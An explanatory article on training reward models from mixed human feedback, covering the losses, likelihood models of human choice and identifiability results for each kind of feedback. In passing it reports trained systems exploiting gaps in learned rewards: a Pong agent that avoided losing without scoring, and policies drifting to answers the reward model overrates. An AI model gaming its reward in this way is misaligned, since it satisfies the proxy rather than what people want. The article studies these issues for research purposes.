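# Learning reward models from mixed human feedback: when preferences, ratings, demonstrations and corrections help or bias one another

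## The kinds of feedback and how a reward model is trained from each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Tasks such as scrambling an egg well or answering a question helpfully have no built-in score, so developers estimate one from what people say about examples.

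People first judge samples of behaviour. Developers then train a reward model, usually a neural network, to predict those judgements, so it can score behaviour that no person has looked at. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system to get high scores from the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the modern pattern for this method, using simulated robots and Atari games. Human judges saw less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

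In that work the three steps ran at the same time. When the researchers instead collected all the judgements at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the trained system exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

Language models follow the same plan with an extra stage at the start. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose methods were also used for ChatGPT. Developers first taught a model to follow instructions from about 10,000 mostly human-written examples. They then trained a reward model on judgements of answers to 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Current recipes have many more rounds, and RLHF is now one component among several. Some developers skip the reward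 model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on people's choices.

### States, actions and returns

A few terms from reinforcement learning recur throughout the subject. The *state* is the situation the system faces, and an *action* is what it does there. For the robot arm that Mehta and Losey (2022) study in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the state consists of the arm's joint positions and the positions of nearby objects, and the action is a joint velocity. A *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, and a *segment* is a short stretch of one. The *return* of a trajectory ξ adds up its rewards:

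R(ξ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Most of this is simpler with a language model. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the language model is the policy. One prompt and one answer make up a complete trajectory, so the return is the answer's score, with no discounting. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from the starting model, because otherwise it tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

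### Six forms of feedback

Two examples can illustrate all the forms of feedback. In the first, from Mehta and Losey, a robot arm on a factory floor has to attach a leg to a chair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes the second from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbots. Somebody asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

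A *comparison* is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better. An observer watches the arm attach the leg twice and prefers the second run; the PRISM user preferred the Ramaphosa answer. People can also rank a longer list, and a ranking of m answers gives m(m−1)/2 pairs. Some interfaces ask for a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". This number is still a comparison, because it doesn't rate A on its own. Anthropic's early chatbot work used an eight-point scale of this kind but, as Lambert notes, trained the reward model only on which answer won.

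A *rating* is a score for one behaviour on its own. For example, the observer gives a run 4 out of 10, or the reader gives "Jacob Zuma" 1 out of 5. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating with two levels.

A *demonstration* is an example of good behaviour that the person produces. For instance, the teacher guides the arm by hand through the whole job, or a writer composes the answer about the president from scratch. A *correction* changes something the system did. When the arm brings the leg in at the wrong angle, the teacher pushes it straight for that part of the motion. Similarly, an editor replaces "Jacob Zuma" with "Cyril Ramaphosa". Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a correction so that the new version must be better than the original.

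A *description* is a judgement about a feature of behaviour, wherever that feature occurs. Examples are "Keeping the leg upright is good" and "Answers about office-holders should mention how recent the information is." Metz and colleagues define it narrowly, as a value that a person attaches to a set of similar states and actions, and add a relative version in which the person compares two such sets. The word is used more loosely for text, where *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, counts any comment in words, such as a request for a more formal tone.

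A *stop* ends behaviour that has become unacceptable. For example, an operator hits the emergency button as the arm swings the chair leg towards a colleague, or a user halts the chatbot three sentences into a biography of the wrong president. Stops are common in practice, but Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL* that they typically don't show what the system should have done instead.

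### From a judgement to a training loss

Training a reward model means choosing a loss, a measure of how badly the model's predictions fit the feedback, and adjusting the network to lower it. Two losses are the most common.

For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R̂(A) for the reward model's score of behaviour A. For a robot this is the sum of the predicted rewards over a segment, and for a chatbot it is the score of the answer. The model assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

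P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / [exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)]

If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the predicted probability that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer is exp 1.5 / (exp 1.5 + exp 0.5) ≈ 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) ≈ 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins.

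The matching loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks Ramaphosa, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks Zuma, it is 1.31, and the gradient on the two scores is nearly three times as large. Christiano and colleagues split a declared tie equally between the two options. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people still make mistakes when the right choice is obvious. Many versions also multiply the score difference by a rationality coefficient, β, which represents how reliably people choose.

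For ratings, the simplest loss is the squared error, the average of (v − R̂(A))² over all rated behaviours, where v is the person's score and R̂(A) is the reward model's prediction for behaviour A. If somebody gives a behaviour 7 and the model predicts 5.5, that behaviour contributes a squared error of 2.25. This loss treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. Baur and colleagues instead treat ratings as ordered categories whose boundaries need not be evenly spaced. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets the boundaries so that the model puts the same share of segments in each category as the person did.

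Metz and colleagues fit their other feedback types into the same two losses:

| Feedback type | What the reward model trains on | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two segments and the person's choice | Bradley-Terry cross-entropy |
| Rating | One segment and its score | Squared error |
| Demonstration | The demonstration as winner over random behaviour | Bradley-Terry cross-entropy |
| Correction | The corrected segment as winner over the original | Bradley-Terry cross-entropy |
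| Description | A typical state and action from a group, with the group's score | Squared error |

For the demonstrations row, the researchers had to choose a losing example to pair with each demonstration, because the data doesn't include one. Random behaviour worked better in their experiments than other imperfect runs. Language-model developers mostly avoid this choice by training the policy to imitate demonstrations directly, a stage they call supervised fine-tuning, before any reward model exists. Stops fit neither loss well, so Baur and colleagues model their timing instead. In their model, the chance of a stop at each step grows with how far the behaviour has fallen short so far.

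### Why comparisons became the default

Comparisons are now so dominant that people often take RLHF to mean learning "from human preferences", as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. The usual explanation for this dominance, that comparisons are easy to give, conflates two claims.

Liu and colleagues claim that choosing between two text answers is often much less work than writing an ideal one. It is at least as plausible that judging is easier than demonstrating when a robot has an unfamiliar body. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, and it is hard to see how anyone would have demonstrated the motion.

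The other claim, that comparing is easier than scoring, has less support. Christiano and colleagues report that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and they give this as their main reason for using comparisons. But their experiment on this point involved no people. They replaced comparisons with the exact total reward of each segment and trained on squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because rewards there varied widely in size, which made the regression hard. On Atari, neither approach was consistently better. These results concern how well a network learns from each kind of label, and they would hold even if people found scoring effortless.

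Studies of real annotators disagree about whether comparing is easier than rating. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds per comparison of paintings and 27.3 seconds per rating. But reaching similar performance takes more comparisons than ratings, so for 1,000 paintings the study estimates about 30 hours of comparing against 38 hours of rating. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time, perhaps because annotators spent much of it reading the captions, although they agreed with each other more when they compared. Participants in the study by White and colleagues found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing. The ease of comparisons therefore seems to depend a good deal on the material, and it is a weak reason for collecting only comparisons.

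### Reasons to want a second type

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30. They got this rough figure by dividing one project's crowdwork bill by its number of samples. A comparison that language models generate and label costs one or two cents. At human prices, it matters how much the reward model learns from each judgement.

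A single comparison gives a reward model little information. White and colleagues stress that it carries one bit, and that an annotator who sees two bad runs cannot say that both are bad. Ratings let the annotator say so. However, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analysed HelpSteer3, a dataset of human judgements of chatbot answers, and found that scores and written comments added only modest information beyond the choice between answers. The test favours comparisons because its target was itself a preference between two answers. The survey accepts that richer feedback is more useful for narrower aims, such as locating the faulty step in a chain of reasoning.

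The kinds of feedback people can give also depend on the person and the task. A factory worker can push a robot arm without being able to say what was wrong with its path, and somebody who cannot write a good legal answer may still recognise one. Mehta and Losey add that the right type of feedback changes as the robot learns, with demonstrations giving the outline of a task and corrections refining details once the robot has roughly learned it. Annotators who compare chatbot answers tend to favour long and flattering ones, and more comparisons from the same people will repeat this bias. Adding a second type of feedback might offset the bias or introduce another.

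None of this shows that mixing feedback types is worth the money, because money spent on one type can't be spent on the other. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, divided fixed numbers of examples between demonstrations and comparisons in over 1,000 training runs, using DPO in place of a reward model. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With larger budgets, a mixture did best, and the proportions mattered a great deal. On three of four tasks, 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, 75% of them demonstrations. Banerjee and colleagues combined human and machine-made comparisons within a $13,000 budget, and the mixture almost always did worse than the better source alone. They mixed sources of one feedback type, but the same budget tradeoff applies to mixing types.

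If a budget B is spent entirely on one type of feedback, at c₁ per judgement, it buys B/c₁ judgements. Adding a second type, at c₂ per judgement, means buying n₁ judgements of the first type and n₂ of the second, with n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ = B, so the mixture contains fewer of the first type. The question is whether the mixture still brings the learned reward closer to what people want than the first type alone would, and whether a policy trained on that reward also comes closer.

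## How different feedback can be read as evidence about one reward

Cross-entropy on comparisons and squared error on ratings have different units, so a developer who trains on both must decide how much each should count. One principled approach is to treat every piece of feedback as evidence about a single hidden reward. For each candidate reward, the developer calculates the *likelihood* of the feedback, which is how probable that feedback would be if the candidate were the true reward. Likelihood means the same thing for a comparison, a push or a press of the stop button, so one calculation can include them all.

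*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general method for writing such likelihoods. The method is still a standard starting point. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops.

### Feedback as a choice among options

In the recipe, a person who gives feedback is choosing from a set of options, often without thinking of it as a choice. The *choice set*, C, contains everything the person could have done. The *grounding function*, ψ, turns each option into a trajectory, because a reward model can score behaviour but not a shove or the press of a button. A third ingredient describes how people choose:

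P(c | R, C) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all options c′ in the choice set, and R(ψ(c)) is the return of the trajectory that option c stands for, or the average return if c stands for several possible trajectories. This rule is the Boltzmann distribution from physics. Suppose three options have returns of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, a person picks the best one 67% of the time and the worst 9% of the time. With β = 3, they pick the best one 95% of the time.

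For a comparison, the choice set is the two runs of the robot arm or the two chatbot answers, and the reward applies directly to each option. The formula then reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

A demonstration also stands for itself, but its choice set contains every trajectory the person could have produced. The teacher who guides the arm through the chair job chooses one path from all possible paths, and a writer chooses one answer from all possible answers. Adding up the returns of all those alternatives is infeasible, so practical methods approximate the sum, for instance by sampling.

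The grounding for corrections is less obvious. When a teacher pushes a robot's arm, the choice set is all the pushes the teacher could have given. Jeon and colleagues ground each momentary push in a whole trajectory by smoothly bending the arm's original path so that it passes through the new position while its start and end stay fixed. The likelihood then compares the bent path with the paths that other pushes would have produced. They also describe a simpler version, in which the choice set contains only the original behaviour and the improved one. This version suits edited text, and the loss that Metz and colleagues use is based on it. It implies only that the new behaviour is better than the old one, not that the correction is close to the best change the person could have made.

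A person who can stop a robot chooses between pressing the stop button and doing nothing. Pressing the button stands for the robot's trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was going to complete. A stop is therefore evidence that standing still has a higher return than carrying on. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses a larger choice set that contains every possible stopping time, so a stop at step 40 is also evidence that it was better to stop then than at step 30.

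Both versions compare the stop with behaviour that never happened. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person can see the robot's planned trajectory. That may be reasonable for a robot arm that displays its path, but someone who stops a chatbot three sentences into a biography doesn't know what the fourth would have said.

The recipe also covers language. The choice set is the instructions the person might have given, and each one stands for all the trajectories that comply with it. Jeon and colleagues use the example "Do not go into the water". A robot could comply by never moving, but considering the alternative instructions rules out this reading, because a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so.

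### What the choice of feedback type reveals

When a person can give several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues call the choice between them the *meta-choice* and argue that it is evidence too. Suppose a factory worker hits the emergency button to stop a robot arm. This suggests that standing still was better than carrying on. If the worker could have pushed the arm instead, it also suggests that no push would have fixed the motion.

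One model treats giving feedback as two Boltzmann choices in a row. The person first picks a type of feedback, favouring types that tend to lead to high returns, and then picks the particular feedback within that type. The first choice has its own rationality coefficient, β₀.

The test used a simulated grid with a goal and some lava, where the person could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout every correction led through lava, so it made sense to switch the robot off, and a learner that took the meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout the sensible response was a correction, and the learner could infer that reaching the goal mattered because the person had not used the off switch. In both layouts, accounting for the meta-choice lowered *regret*, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one.

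The benefit of learning from a person's choice of feedback type depended on the person having good reasons for that choice. When the simulated person picked a type at random and the learner assumed the choice was deliberate, regret was high. Real people may press a button because it is closer, and Jeon and colleagues accept that effort could affect the choice. When the developer decides which type to ask for, as in most annotation work, the person makes no choice of type to learn from.

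### Likelihoods for demonstrations and stops

The general recipe isn't always the best description of a particular type of feedback. For demonstrations, it assumes the teacher chooses a whole trajectory in advance. Ghosal and colleagues point out that this is impossible when the results of actions are partly random. If the chair leg slips in the gripper, the teacher has to respond to wherever it ends up.

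They and Baur and colleagues therefore model a demonstration as a series of choices between actions:

P(ξ | R) = Π exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The product runs over the steps of the demonstration, and the sum runs over all actions b that were possible in state s. Q(s, a), the *Q-value*, is the return a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Moving the arm away from the chair to get round a colleague may earn nothing at that step, but it has a high Q-value because it makes later reward possible. Finding Q-values for a candidate reward takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out what good behaviour would be under that reward, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem. For a chatbot whose whole answer counts as one action, the Q-value is the answer's score, so this extra computation isn't needed.

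For stops, Baur and colleagues use a *hazard model*, which gives the chance that an event happens now if it hasn't happened yet. At step τ, the chance of a stop is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ Σ ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ)

The sum runs over all steps t up to τ. The shortfall Δₜ is the Q-value of the best available action at step t minus that of the action the robot took. A larger λ describes a stricter supervisor, and a ρ below 1 gives older mistakes less weight.

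Suppose λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, and the arm makes two perfect moves, then one with a shortfall of 1 and one with a shortfall of 2. The chance of a stop is zero at the first two steps, 39% at the third and, if the supervisor hasn't yet intervened, 78% at the fourth. The chance that all four steps pass without a stop is 14%. A run that nobody stops is also evidence, because it counts against any candidate reward under which the supervisor should have stepped in much earlier.

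It is uncertain how well this describes real supervisors. *Q-OIL* (2026) compares real and simulated interventions in which a person takes over from a robot. Simulated supervisors who stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking of learning algorithms as real people, while those who reacted to suboptimal actions produced a different one. However, taking over isn't the same as stopping. Baur and colleagues also add up shortfalls over time, which may be closer to responding to stalled progress than reacting to one bad action is. *MILE* (2025) also accounts for the effort of intervening and what the person believes the robot is about to do. If either matters much, not stopping is weak evidence that all was well.

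### Why a rating is not a measurement of reward

The ordered categories that Baur and colleagues use for ratings come from the *ordered logit* model. It assumes that a person forms a noisy impression of how good a behaviour is and reports the category that the impression falls into. The boundaries between categories are *cutpoints*, κ₁ < κ₂ < …, and the probability of rating k is

P(rating = k | R) = F(κₖ − R(ξ)) − F(κₖ₋₁ − R(ξ))

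where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. The lowest category has no lower boundary and the highest has no upper one.

Squared error would be simpler, but a rating conveys only order, not distance. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, note that one could replace the labels 1 to 5 with A to E, or with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, and lose no information. But averages depend on the labels. If two people both give one answer a 3, and give another answer a 1 and a 4, the first answer has the higher average with the usual labels (3 against 2.5) but the lower average with the alternative numbers (7 against 8.5). A reward model trained on squared error would change its ranking in the same way, even though the raters' opinions had not changed.

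Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether the sum of several rating questions can count as a measurement. According to Syiem and Velloso, they largely agree that the answer to a single question can't. Squared error causes a further problem at the top of the scale, because it penalizes a reward model that predicts 7 for an answer rated 5 out of 5, even if the answer is far better than others with the same rating. In the ordered logit model, a 5 means only that the person's impression was above the last cutpoint.

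The same approach works for comparisons that come with a strength, such as "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies cutpoints to the difference between two answers' scores and learns them together with the reward model, whereas existing methods set fixed margins or weights by hand. The main version of the method had a modest advantage, with the highest overall score in seven of twelve combinations of training data, language model and benchmark.

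In a second experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted the training labels by one level. Even when they shifted every label, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench barely changed, because the cutpoints moved as well. Cutpoints can therefore adjust for a habit that all annotators share, such as reluctance to use the word "significantly", but one common set of cutpoints couldn't adjust for differences between a harsh annotator and a generous one.

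Even with suitable cutpoints, it isn't clear what people are rating. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot for doing better or worse than they expected. They therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the trajectory the person had expected. On this view, a thumbs-down is a comparison with an option that isn't in the data. As a system improves and expectations rise, the same behaviour might get a worse rating.

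### Multiplying the evidence

Once each type has a likelihood, Bayes' theorem combines them. Let P(R) be the *prior*, the probability of a candidate reward before any feedback, and let d₁ to dₙ be the items of feedback. The *posterior*, the probability of that reward after all the feedback, is

P(R | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(d₁ | R) × … × P(dₙ | R)

Each item can be of a different type, with its own choice set, grounding and β. The order in which they arrive makes no difference.

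The multiplication assumes that feedback items are independent given the reward. Two judgements of an answer may both be favourable because the answer is good, but once the true reward is fixed, one judgement should not help predict the other. Someone who wrongly thinks that Jacob Zuma is still president breaks this assumption by preferring the answer that names him and also rating it highly, so the product counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

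Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of losses. Cross-entropy on comparisons is one such loss, and so is squared error on ratings, up to a constant, if ratings equal the true return plus Gaussian noise with a variance of one half. A developer who adds the two losses with equal weight is assuming this noise distribution, perhaps without noticing.

A small example shows how a comparison and a rating combine. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and two hypotheses about their rewards. Under H1, A has a reward of 2 and B has 0. Under H2, the rewards are swapped. The hypotheses are equally probable at first, and β is 1. An annotator prefers A to B, then rates B on a three-level scale with cutpoints at 0.5 and 1.5.

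| Feedback | Likelihood under H1 | Likelihood under H2 | Resulting odds for H1 | Resulting probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| Then B rated "low" | 0.62 | 0.18 | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| Or B rated "middle" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| Or B rated "high" | 0.18 | 0.62 | 2.2 to 1 | 68% |

A "low" rating multiplies the odds of 7.4 from the comparison by 0.62/0.18, or about 3.4, which gives odds of about 25. A "high" rating divides the odds by the same factor. A "middle" rating is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

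The two judgements in the last row seem to conflict partly because the list of hypotheses is so short. Suppose there is a third hypothesis, H3, under which both answers have a reward of 2, and all three hypotheses have equal prior probability. After the comparison and the "high" rating, H3 has a probability of 57%, H1 has 29% and H2 has 14%. The most probable explanation is then that both answers are good and the annotator had to pick one. Two types of feedback can therefore seem to disagree because the set of candidate rewards is too narrow, rather than because somebody made a mistake.

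The result also depends on β. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that with comparisons alone, changing β usually has the same effect as rescaling all the rewards, so developers can often ignore it. A second type of feedback fixes the scale, and β then controls how much the comparison counts. With β = 0.5 in the original two-hypothesis example, the comparison gives odds of only 2.7 to 1, and a "high" rating of B lowers the probability of H1 to 44%, so the same two judgements now favour H2.

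### People are not Boltzmann choosers

Jeon and colleagues defend the Boltzmann rule by imagining a person who settles for good enough options, so that their choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average. Of the many patterns of choice that would produce this shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution is the one with the greatest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions. Each size of shortfall corresponds to one value of β. This is a good reason to start from the Boltzmann rule when nothing else is known about a person, but researchers already know a great deal about how people choose.

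Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. A conscientious person may evaluate a system differently from a careless one. A doctor may assess a medical system's output more carefully than a phone user assesses an assistant, and a person's energy and motivation can change during a session. A single β for each feedback type cannot represent these differences. The paper is a call for research and contains no experiments, so it does not establish how much damage this simplification does. Lindner and El-Assady also concede that simple models of people keep learning tractable, which is the main argument for using them.

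*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out a more specific fault in the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people know the exact value of every option and make mistakes only at random. Real people often choose badly because they misjudge what an option is worth.

People may also be judging something other than return. Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of −1 at every step, and an annotator compares two clips of two steps each. In one the arm moves towards the chair, and in the other it moves away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes this argument with a similar example. The alternative is to assume that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. *Influencing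 Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that this assumption fits real preferences better, but that the standard one remains attractive because it makes learning simpler. The choice may matter less for chatbots, since the usual training method for language models can be derived from either assumption.

An even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good or that annotators didn't look closely, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that limited attention only rescales the reward if it is the same for every comparison. If people attend more closely to some comparisons than to others, there may be no set of scores that reproduces their choices. The single hidden reward that all the likelihoods refer to would then not exist, at least as a description of what people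 choose.

The assumed choice set can also be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only one the shopper noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper bag will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. The effect of such errors ranges from none, on average, to the robot learning the opposite of what the person wants.

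Even with a complete list of options, the Boltzmann rule can mispredict choices when some options are nearly identical. *LESS is More* (2020) considers a choice between passing on the left and passing on the right, where both are equally good. The rule gives each a probability of 0.5. If the list contains three nearly identical routes on the right, the predicted chance of going left drops to 0.25, although the person faces the same decision. Text demonstrations are prone to this problem because some answers can be reworded in many more ways than others.

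### How good an approximation has to be

One reply is that every model of people is false and this one only needs to be close enough for the learned reward to be useful. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) tested this reply for demonstrations and found two results that seem to conflict.

First, they proved that a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the learned reward. The proof works by giving the imaginary person a bias at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is an unlikely coincidence in practice. Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that the person's choices respond smoothly and consistently to changes in the reward. Under this assumption,

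average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real person and the model

The divergence measures how much the model's action probabilities differ from the person's, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward. Experiments in grid worlds, and in a lunar landing game with demonstrations from real people, agreed with the optimistic result. But the assumption can fail even in simple navigation tasks. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so a better model of the person lowers the largest possible error but may not lower the actual error.

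The formula is also of little help when the model of the person is badly wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) examines a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead, and so heads for a nearby reward instead of a larger, more distant one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one. In these experiments, using the wrong model of the person did much more harm than the irrationality itself.

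Ghosal and colleagues are more hopeful. They found that estimating β from a person's own feedback improved the learned reward even when that person had systematic biases, both in simulation and with real users. But they compared this with a default β of 1, which shows that a fitted Boltzmann model beats an unfitted one, not that the fitted model is good enough. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary between comparisons, so that judgements likely to be unreliable count for less.

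These results make the Boltzmann rule a reasonable working assumption when people's errors are small or look like noise. They give less support for using it with mixed feedback, because Hong and colleagues' limit applies to one likelihood for one type of feedback. It does not cover cases where a developer multiplies several likelihoods whose errors are in the same direction.

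## What each type leaves undetermined, and when that matters for training

Even unlimited, error-free feedback of one type is usually consistent with many different rewards. The reward is then *partially identifiable*, meaning that the feedback can only narrow it down to a set of candidates. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what this set contains for demonstrations and for comparisons. They also stress that the ambiguity is harmless if every candidate leads to the same result. For example, a developer who only wants the best policy can use any reward that produces it.

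### Two rewards with the same best policy

The best-known way to change a reward without changing the best policy is *potential shaping*. A potential Φ gives each state a number, with 0 for states where the task ends. Shaping then changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward here depends on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. The extra terms cancel along a trajectory because the system gains an amount on entering each state and loses the same amount on leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the start state. All trajectories from the same start state therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

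Suppose a chair leg can be on the table, lined up with the chair, or attached. The robot arm can line the leg up and then attach it, or force it straight in. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for the lined-up state and 0 for the other two.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Table to lined up | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Lined up to attached | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Table to attached, by force | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 5 |

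Lining up first has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the shaped one. Forcing the leg in has a return of 5 under both. Lining up first is therefore the best policy under both, even though the shaped reward is given for preparing the job rather than finishing it.

Comparisons of short clips can separate these two rewards, but demonstrations of the job and comparisons of complete runs can't. Someone judging by the original reward prefers a clip of the arm attaching the lined-up leg over a clip of it lining the leg up (10 against 0), while someone judging by the shaped reward prefers the clip of it lining the leg up (9 against 0).

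### What demonstrations and comparisons cannot settle

The table gives the main results that Skalse and colleagues proved, assuming unlimited feedback and, where people make Boltzmann errors, a known β.

| Feedback | Changes to the reward that leave the feedback the same |
|---|---|
| Errorless demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the demonstrations visit |
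| Boltzmann demonstrations | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average; any change to unreachable moves |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start state; any change to unreachable moves |
| Boltzmann comparisons of segments of any length | Any change to impossible moves |
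| Errorless comparisons of segments of any length | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some environments, any change that keeps zeros at zero and single-step rewards in order; any change to impossible moves |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at every start state; any change to unreachable moves |

Errorless demonstrations leave much of the reward undetermined. They show that lining up the leg is better than forcing it, but not by how much, so forcing it could be worth 8.9 or −100. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, and a system that has learned the order A, C, B. The system correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. Testing the policy only where A is reachable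 would not expose the mistake.

The ambiguity about outcomes in the second row can also cause trouble later if the outcome probabilities change. Suppose the arm's gripper holds the leg half the time and drops it half the time. A reward of 10 for holding and 0 for dropping averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for holding and 10 for dropping, so demonstrations with this gripper fit both. With a new gripper that drops the leg only 10% of the time, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the outcome probabilities change, this kind of ambiguity allows the average reward to take any value. The ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action and can't vary with the outcome.

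Errorless comparisons leave more undetermined than noisy ones. A person who never errs chooses the better behaviour whether the gap in return is 0.1 or 100. With β = 1, a Boltzmann chooser picks the better one 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 4, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. Noisy comparisons can therefore provide *cardinal* information (the size of differences) as well as *ordinal* information (order alone), but recovering the cardinal information requires knowing the exact form of the noise and how often people choose each option in each pair.

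Knowing the order of outcomes is often not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are partly random. For example, a slow route might always end in a middling result, while a fast route ends in the best result half the time and the worst half the time. Errorless comparisons establish only the order of the three results. If their returns are 10, 8 and 0, the slow route is better, but if they are 10, 2 and 0, the fast route is. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most types of feedback are enough to find the best policy in the environment where people gave it, but that errorless comparisons are a notable exception.

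### What a second type can add

When a developer combines two types of feedback, only rewards that fit both remain. Skalse and colleagues prove that the combination is strictly less ambiguous than either type alone if each type can distinguish some rewards that the other can't.

The chair example has such a pair. Errorless comparisons of clips distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, but not from a reward twice as large. Boltzmann demonstrations can't distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, but they can distinguish it from the doubled one, because with β = 1 doubling the reward cuts the chance that a teacher forces the leg in from 1.8% to 0.03%. Using both types of feedback rules out both the shaped and the doubled reward.

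If one type of feedback determines everything about the reward that another could, adding the second type doesn't help in the long run. Skalse and colleagues note that most types seem to have similar ambiguity within a single environment, and suggest that feedback from several environments may help more. The similarity weakens the common argument that feedback types complement one another, at least when data is unlimited. With limited data, a second type may still resolve some of the ambiguity sooner.

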